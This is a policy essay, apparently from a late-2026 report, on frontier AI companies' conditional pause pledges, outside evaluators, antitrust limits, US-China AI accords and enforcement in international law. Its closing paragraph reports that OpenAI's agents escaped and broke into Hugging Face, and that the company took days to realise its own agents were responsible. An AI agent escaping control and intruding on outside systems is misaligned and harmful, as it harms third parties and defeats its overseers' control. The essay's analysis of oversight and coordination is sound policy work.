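The new version does make one kind of backsliding more visible. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must publish an analysis of the competition and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. At least 200 employees must also see the full risk report. These requirements don't give competitors a role, but they make it harder for a chief executive to invoke competition casually.

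### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the promise to delay. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in force since July 8, as the current one on December 2. It covers three situations:

- Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
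- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second of these is a conditional commitment of the kind that suits an assurance problem. It binds Anthropic only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless developer is enough to release it. If Anthropic had four such competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41 percent.

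The appendix requires no delay if competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one. This situation is probably both the most dangerous and the most likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

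The appendix came closer to applying in November. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and one way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in a November 10 filing that it had met this threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The filing contains no dates for the future models, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

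Small differences in measurement matter here. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, if normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled pace multiplies it by 81. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the figures in Anthropic's private August report that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97. With the same baseline, effective computing power would grow 76-fold instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

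If people with access to the private data cannot determine whether a company has crossed the line, a competitor in another country is unlikely to be able to. Zinner also reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and added in November that this had already occurred. A company could therefore violate a limit on self-improvement without noticing until later.

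Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company disclosed it in a prospectus, where misleading statements can lead to shareholder lawsuits. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that legal liability may make companies disclose information sooner than a voluntary policy does.

### Similar clauses at other companies

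In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

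The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a single careless release, but the limit depends on how weak the other developer's safeguards are. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on an invented scale from 0 to 10. If a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 6, OpenAI could move to 7. If the rival is at 2, OpenAI could move to 3, provided it judged that the extra risk to the world was small. That judgement is easier to make when the rival's safeguards are weaker, because an attacker who can already use the rival's model gains less from OpenAI's.

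Google DeepMind included a broader condition in the *Frontier Safety Framework* it published in February 2025. It recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they benefit society much less if only one company applies them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition could apply even if no particular rival had misbehaved. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published the same month, contains a less obvious version, under which Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A new model is less likely to meet that test once other models can enable the same outcome, so a rival's release can lower the assessed risk without any special exemption.

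There is a reasonable case for all these clauses, since it would be odd for a company to give up a product to prevent an attack that anyone could carry out with a free model. But when several companies reason this way at once, each can cite the others' weaker safeguards, and a follower that releases model weights can loosen the requirements on everyone ahead of it. Anthropic's appendix could work in the other direction, since it promises to match competitors if they are all careful. But that requires good evidence about every one of them, which is harder to get than the evidence OpenAI's clause requires, that one developer is careless.

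### What audits of voluntary commitments found

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined by the following summer. Their promises included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased weights and sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

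OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These figures measure public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it never discussed would also score zero. This is a serious flaw for an auditor trying to learn how safe the weights are, but it matters less to a rival deciding whom to trust, because the rival cannot see undisclosed security either.

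At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52 percent.

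Companies most often lacked the items that a joint limit would need. Almost none had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, and few had specified the capability at which they would pause. They also had no systematic way to look for unknown risks. SaferAI's criteria may be too strict for AI, because they come from older industries with decades of accident data. Still, a promise to stop at a threshold means little until someone specifies the threshold. Anthropic had done more than most companies to specify its thresholds, and its experience with ambiguous ones helps explain why others were reluctant to do the same.

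Neither audit could show whether companies keep promises when it hurts, since a rubric for documents mostly rewards good documents.

### What Chinese developers have pledged

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was among the original signatories in Seoul, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI assessed came from a Chinese company. In China, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 under a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, points out that these commitments closely resemble the Western ones.

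Much less is known about whether Chinese developers comply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades, while the best grade, Anthropic's, was a C+. The index relies heavily on what companies publish about themselves, which puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage because they answer mainly to regulators and are less used to disclosing information voluntarily. There is more direct evidence about Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks in the test that The Next Web described. That result is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep severe risks below a threshold, but it is weak evidence about the other Chinese companies.

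American companies have imperfect records too, as a Chinese negotiator could point out. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, and its decision to stop promising a unilateral pause is hard to reconcile with them.

### The offers of 2026

Anthropic made its most specific offer in June, when it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. This expectation is weaker than the promise Anthropic removed in February, and the conditions for slowing down, which include an adjudicator, depend on institutions that do not exist.

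The Pacing the Frontier letter followed in July, with signers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies. It asks the government to support tools for slowing AI development but does not say when anyone should use them, and the signatures do not commit any employer to anything. Many of the signers own shares or options in companies that a slowdown could hurt, so the letter is still useful evidence that some people inside the developers favor joint restraint. It does not show that their view prevails there.

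*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the letter's name in September and proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

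One objection to all conditional offers is that a developer gives up nothing by making them while the condition cannot be met. Suppose a developer secretly prefers the race. It would lose 10 units of benefit by joining a pause and gain 1 by looking responsible. If there is a 5 percent chance that the condition will be met, the expected loss from making the offer is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so the developer makes it. The offer begins to separate sincere developers from the rest only when the chance rises above 10 percent. Even then, an insincere developer could make the offer and back out later.

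On this reasoning, a developer shows it is sincere by making the condition easier to meet, or by giving something up before it is met. Anthropic has done some of both. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

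Six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the best open Chinese model, so the delay could hurt Anthropic commercially. The safety benefit is probably smaller than that harm. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued during it, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait looks more useful. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three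 and a half to five months. All of these are median estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty.

The other objection is that the offers serve commercial ends. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, written around the company's public offering in November, accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors and employees while weakening its pledges. Its signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, and several people who run or founded competing companies. The accusation may have merit, since people who agree on little else share it, though some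 of them would gain if Anthropic lost its reputation.

A leading company benefits from a freeze that preserves its lead, and benefits even more if its rivals' supply of chips stays limited. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". There is a security argument for this, but a Chinese developer would see an offer to stop in second place and remain short of chips. The offer could still be sincere, since a company can want something that is both safe and profitable, but an offer on terms that favour the leader is little evidence that it would accept worse ones.

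Amodei also writes that pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. His position is consistent if pacing means slowing down and pausing means stopping, which is roughly the distinction he makes. But a rival considering years of work on verification would want to know how far Anthropic's June offer extends. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research immediately and then try to negotiate with China, arguing that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to Anthropic's underlying strategy of a "race to the top", in which it stays at the frontier so that others copy its safety practices, though they may also copy its pace.

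### Why companies may not be allowed to agree

Antitrust law may be an obstacle even for sincere companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, without weighing its benefits. Violators can face criminal charges, and private parties who sue can recover three times their losses.

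A pause in training means fewer or later products, so a court could well see it as a limit on output. Good intentions would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide among themselves that competition is harmful. AI companies would have to argue that their agreement was closer to an ordinary safety standard, which courts judge by its overall effect on competition. A shared method for testing models would probably have a good chance, but an agreement not to train larger models this year looks much harder to defend.

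In economic terms, a verified pause in AI development resembles a cartel. Each member of a cartel would gain by secretly producing more, so the members need ways to detect and punish cheating. Antitrust enforcers look for such monitoring and punishment arrangements.

| Feature of a pause | Why the pause needs it | Why it adds legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A precise limit on training | Vague limits are easy to evade | It looks like an agreed limit on output |
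| Every frontier developer takes part | One that stays out can overtake the rest | Together they control the market |
| Regular data on each other's training runs | It shortens the detection lag | Rivals learn one another's plans |
| Penalties for violators | They deter cheating | Joint punishment can amount to an illegal boycott |

An independent evaluator could reduce the risk in the third row by collecting the data and telling the companies only whether each had complied, but this would not help with the other rows. Dropping the penalties and leaving the limit vague would make the agreement legally safer but remove most of its value.

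The five state legislators who asked developers to negotiate a joint framework cannot grant them antitrust immunity merely by asking. A state can shield such an agreement only if it has a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the result. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from federal officials was no defence without authority from Congress. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

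Antitrust law leaves companies some ways to coordinate. They may lobby together for a law that would bind them all, since the courts protect joint petitions to government. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption for AI safety. Each company can also slow down by itself. A published policy like Anthropic's appendix lets a company respond to rivals without an agreement, but it then has no right to see the evidence on which its response depends.

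Antitrust law explains some of the companies' caution about a joint pause, but it is also an excuse. A company that really wanted a pause could submit a draft agreement to the Justice Department or ask Congress for a narrow exemption, and accept supervision in return.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The most concrete change since the summer has been the introduction of outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

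OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication. More organisations take part than at Anthropic, but the limits on scope could matter a great deal if they excluded a worrying project.

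METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report gives some idea of what such access can achieve. METR's staff saw a private version of the report and extensive other data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration in AI progress. METR could publish this unflattering conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. This is a sensible compromise because it lets readers know where the gaps are.

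However, Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models, which are central to Anthropic's claim that it has crossed its threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". The trade-off between monitoring and secrecy in the formal models thus appears even between an American company and a friendly American nonprofit. A Chinese developer would have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence the developer could not see, and would have less reason to trust that judgement.

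Bank examiners also have a regulator behind them that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish a report. Under the scaling policy, its findings may embarrass Anthropic or persuade the board, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether development continues. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and to let the government block dangerous training and releases. This would put enforcement power behind the evaluators, at least in the United States.

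Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would be a good trial for checking compliance. It has a clear start and end, and staff with broad access could probably tell whether researchers had used a new model too soon. If METR published the finding each time, rivals would get their first regular evidence of whether a frontier developer keeps to a limit that slows it down.

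## What existing accords say about checking and punishing violations

Governments can fine companies and close data centres at home. To bind developers elsewhere, they need either an accord (any international agreement on AI, from a declaration to a treaty) or a law that foreign companies would lose too much by ignoring. The table compares the main examples.

| Instrument | Parties | Main obligations | Who checks | Consequences of a violation |
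| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None that bind | Nobody | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | States that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI affects them | National bodies; states also report to a conference of the parties | Negotiation |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all 193 UN members | None | Nobody; the panel assesses evidence, not compliance | None |
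| US-China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | The US and China | Talk, and set up the channel | Nobody named | None published |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based | For the most powerful general models: testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | European Commission | Fines, or restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| US export controls | American exporters and many foreign users of American technology | Get a licence before transferring listed items | US Commerce Department | Fines, prison, loss of access to American technology |

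### Promises without a checker

Countries including America and China signed a declaration at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Getting both countries to sign the same warning was an achievement, but the signatories only resolved to identify shared risks and develop their own policies. Companies made more specific commitments in Seoul six months later, but neither agreement included an international body to check compliance.

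The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot inspect developers or penalise states. Parties must resolve disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave on about three months' notice.

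The exemptions matter even more for frontier AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although it must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run under the declare-and-hold agreement would probably be exempt as research, and a government could also invoke national security. These exemptions make the convention a poor precedent for limits on training, though its drafters were mainly concerned with other harms, such as discrimination and unfair official decisions. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, and China has not signed it.

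### The UN bodies and the summits of 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at the opening session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. This restraint may be useful, because governments that disagree about the danger are unlikely to agree on a limit, and a panel that both Washington and Beijing could cite might narrow that disagreement. But the panel warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

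The Dialogue is a less promising place to negotiate limits. All 193 member states can take part, but about 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in two of them, according to the panel's report. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Chatham House adds that the UN's consensus process tends to weaken texts until everyone will accept them. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

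Other meetings in 2026 produced few obligations. In February the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi ended with a voluntary declaration that both the United States and China endorsed. In June the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, adopted nine declarations at Évian, but the texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies voluntarily report how they manage AI risks. Ministers had updated its reporting framework a month earlier. Later in June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement supporting AI growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tanner and colleagues describe as part of an alternative structure for governing AI. Because the United States and China are each gathering partners around their own institutions,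 neither has an obvious neutral body that it could ask to carry out inspections.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments have made more progress in direct talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September, Chinese and American officials discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade talks. (Officials had met separately about AI in Geneva in 2024.) Days later, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

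The published terms are very short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. They match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government writes "AI". Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

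At least some people on the Chinese side wanted more. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed people involved in the talks for its preview of the November agenda, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. The last item is a modest enforcement clause. The proposal is some evidence against the common assumption that Beijing wants only vague statements, though an article from a state-linked account is not a negotiating position.

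There is no clear public evidence that the US-China AI dialogue planned for November took place, and neither government has published a result. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met on November 19, and five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. Officials may have met quietly, or the talks may have been delayed. Either way, outsiders cannot point to an agreed definition, a reporting deadline or a shared test.

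Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain always under human control. It does not mention military operations or an agreement about them.

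The accounts are compatible, but a violation would be hard to establish when only one side has described the promise. If Bessent's version is right, the promise goes further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would also be a change from February 2026, when both countries declined to sign non-binding principles on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. But "major" has no published definition, and an officer who approves a machine's target list in seconds arguably counts as involved.

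### The American and Chinese cases

The Trump administration objects to global AI rules in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that international bodies have promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for surveillance. On this view, global rules would slow the countries that obey them and give authoritarian governments a say over free countries' technology. The administration sees staying ahead as the way to stay safe, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

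Much of this is a reasonable objection to a slow, universal regulator with political appointees. It is less persuasive against a narrow agreement between two powers on a few measurable limits. Such an agreement would need no general authority over AI. The administration itself has agreed to the incident channel, although Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

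China presents itself as the defender of multilateral rules. Asked about the new dialogue, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel for a fair global system of AI governance and that China was also willing to talk with the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asserts every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive blocs and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. An American proposal to cap training while restricting chips would be hard to reconcile with those principles.

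This appeals to countries without frontier developers. But a UN-centred system would rely on institutions that cannot inspect China's laboratories, so it would require little of Beijing. The reporter who questioned Guo suggested that the new channel, with its narrow focus on safety and alerts between particular parties, looked more like the American approach than the Chinese one. Beijing accepted it anyway, which suggests its preference for the UN need not prevent a bilateral deal.

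### Power over developers within reach

The EU AI Act binds foreign developers without a treaty, since any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply, wherever it is based. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and order its withdrawal. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

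For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. That is a serious penalty, but a developer might pay it if it thought a lead of several months was worth more. Exclusion from the EU market would probably hurt more. Neither threat would do much to deter a Chinese developer that has no European assets and gives its model weights away. The act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not generally cover research before a product reaches the market. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally to build the next one without selling it in Europe.

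The US government acts faster and less predictably toward American developers. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to new models before release, and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Later that month, the government issued the export-control order that kept two Anthropic models off the market until July 1. A Chinese negotiator could conclude that Washington can clearly make its companies obey a limit if it signs one, but also that it can act abruptly, under a law designed to keep technology from foreigners. That law restricts who may receive a model rather than what a company may train.

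The Chinese government has comparable authority at home. Since 2023 it has required many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Outside its borders, each government has to rely on substitutes such as chip controls.

Those controls do not fully block China's access to advanced chips. On December 8, 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, some of which workers had relabelled with the name of a fake company. On the same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. The H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026, although Bessent said there had been few orders. Chinese companies can also rent chips in a third country without importing them, and the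 Commerce Department did not move to restrict this until mid-November.

Even a small amount of smuggling can matter. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power was equivalent to 660,000 H100s. A developer with 1 percent of that, or 6,600 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (about 40 percent of peak), could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 44 days. Frontier runs are now much larger, so the controls still slow China down, but they cannot stop smaller runs like this one.

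A one-sided control also gives the other government no reason to help enforce it. Chinese officials have little interest in finding chips that American law bars Chinese companies from having. Under a joint limit, Beijing would have promised to find them, and a large hidden cluster would be evidence against Beijing as well as the smuggler. Washington could, however, offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. Amodei's proposal to coordinate with China while keeping the controls would give up that option.

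### Remedies in international law

If the two governments turned the declare-and-hold agreement into a treaty and the United States then found an undeclared Chinese training run, the law of treaties would let it suspend or end the treaty for a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a state must normally give notice and wait at least three months before acting, except in cases of special urgency. Three months is about as long as the lead Raschka measured. The United States would surely plead urgency, but if it succeeded, it would only be free to resume the race. If the agreement were a political declaration instead, the United States could leave at once, with the same result.

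When one state breaches an obligation, another may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation themselves, such as suspending a trade commitment. Their purpose is to bring the violator back into compliance. Under the accepted conditions, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. Applying them to AI is harder because a state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does. Unless an AI treaty obliged each government to prevent violations by its developers, a government could blame the company and deny any breach of its own.

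Countermeasures against a leading power invite retaliation. America has an advantage in chips, but China responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many advanced products need. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to appropriate levels, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China could therefore punish an American violation, even though it cannot cut off America's chips. This mutual vulnerability could support an agreement if each side used its leverage only in response to proven violations. At present both use it in ordinary trade disputes, which makes it a much less precise threat.

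The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and has done so in some nuclear cases. But the United States and China are permanent members and can each veto measures against themselves. Courts are little better, because they generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, but the United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 China likewise rejected an arbitral ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

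According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration at Shenzhen that calls the principle of state consent "of paramount importance" and warns the International Criminal Court and similar bodies not to abuse their jurisdiction. The declaration does not mention AI, and the leaders may have been thinking mainly of their own officials' immunity. But an AI accord would need someone to rule on disputed tests and training runs, and these governments had just reaffirmed their dislike of outside judges.

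The remaining penalty is loss of market access, which can work well against a company but is less effective against a state. The United States and China both have enormous home markets, and a government that thinks AI will decide its security can subsidise a developer that loses foreign sales. Middle powers would also have to give up access to the models or chips of the country they were punishing, and Chatham House finds that many of them already prioritise access over strict governance.

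### A draft treaty with enforcement

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, published a draft agreement meant to fill this gap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.). A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

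These limits are far stricter than a freeze at the level of today's largest models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, 20 times the limit. DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 took about 3 × 10²⁴ and needed only some 2,000 chips for less than two months. The limit is set low to allow for better methods. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in just over two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

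The response to a violation begins with measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, a party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "protective actions" against them, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and limited to stopping the project, and the acting state must explain them publicly. Countries outside the agreement can also be targeted, so refusing to join or withdrawing would give no protection.

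This follows from the belief that the first superintelligence could kill everyone. A violator that expects a permanent lead will not fear sanctions that come a year later, and the draft at least provides for stopping it in time. Because the parties would agree in advance on what triggers an attack, an attack should also be less likely to come as a surprise than under MAIM, the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues.

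The legal basis is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some states accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but training a model falls well short of both an actual and an imminent attack. A treaty cannot remove the rights of countries that have not joined it, and the Charter overrides conflicting treaties.

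A bigger problem is that nobody may be willing to act, since attacking a Chinese or American data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power. Scher and Barnett, who helped write the draft, had earlier doubted in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that leaders would carry out such attacks. The threat is more credible against a small state, so in practice the enforcers would probably be exempt from the strongest enforcement. That would make it harder to recruit other countries, many of which would already be giving up the chance to develop frontier AI.

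Critics who think extinction is much less likely will find the research ban excessive in any legal form. The ban would restrict scientists and publications as well as data centres, and a government could misuse it against people it disliked. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Their draft is most useful as an estimate of what enforcement would require if they are right about the danger.

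### Starting with warnings

An incident channel requires much less, since it can work without a cap on training, access to weights or agreement about who should lead. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing could have mistaken the intrusion for an American government attack. A prompt explanation might have prevented retaliation, but OpenAI would first have had to realise that its own agents were responsible, which took days in the real incident.

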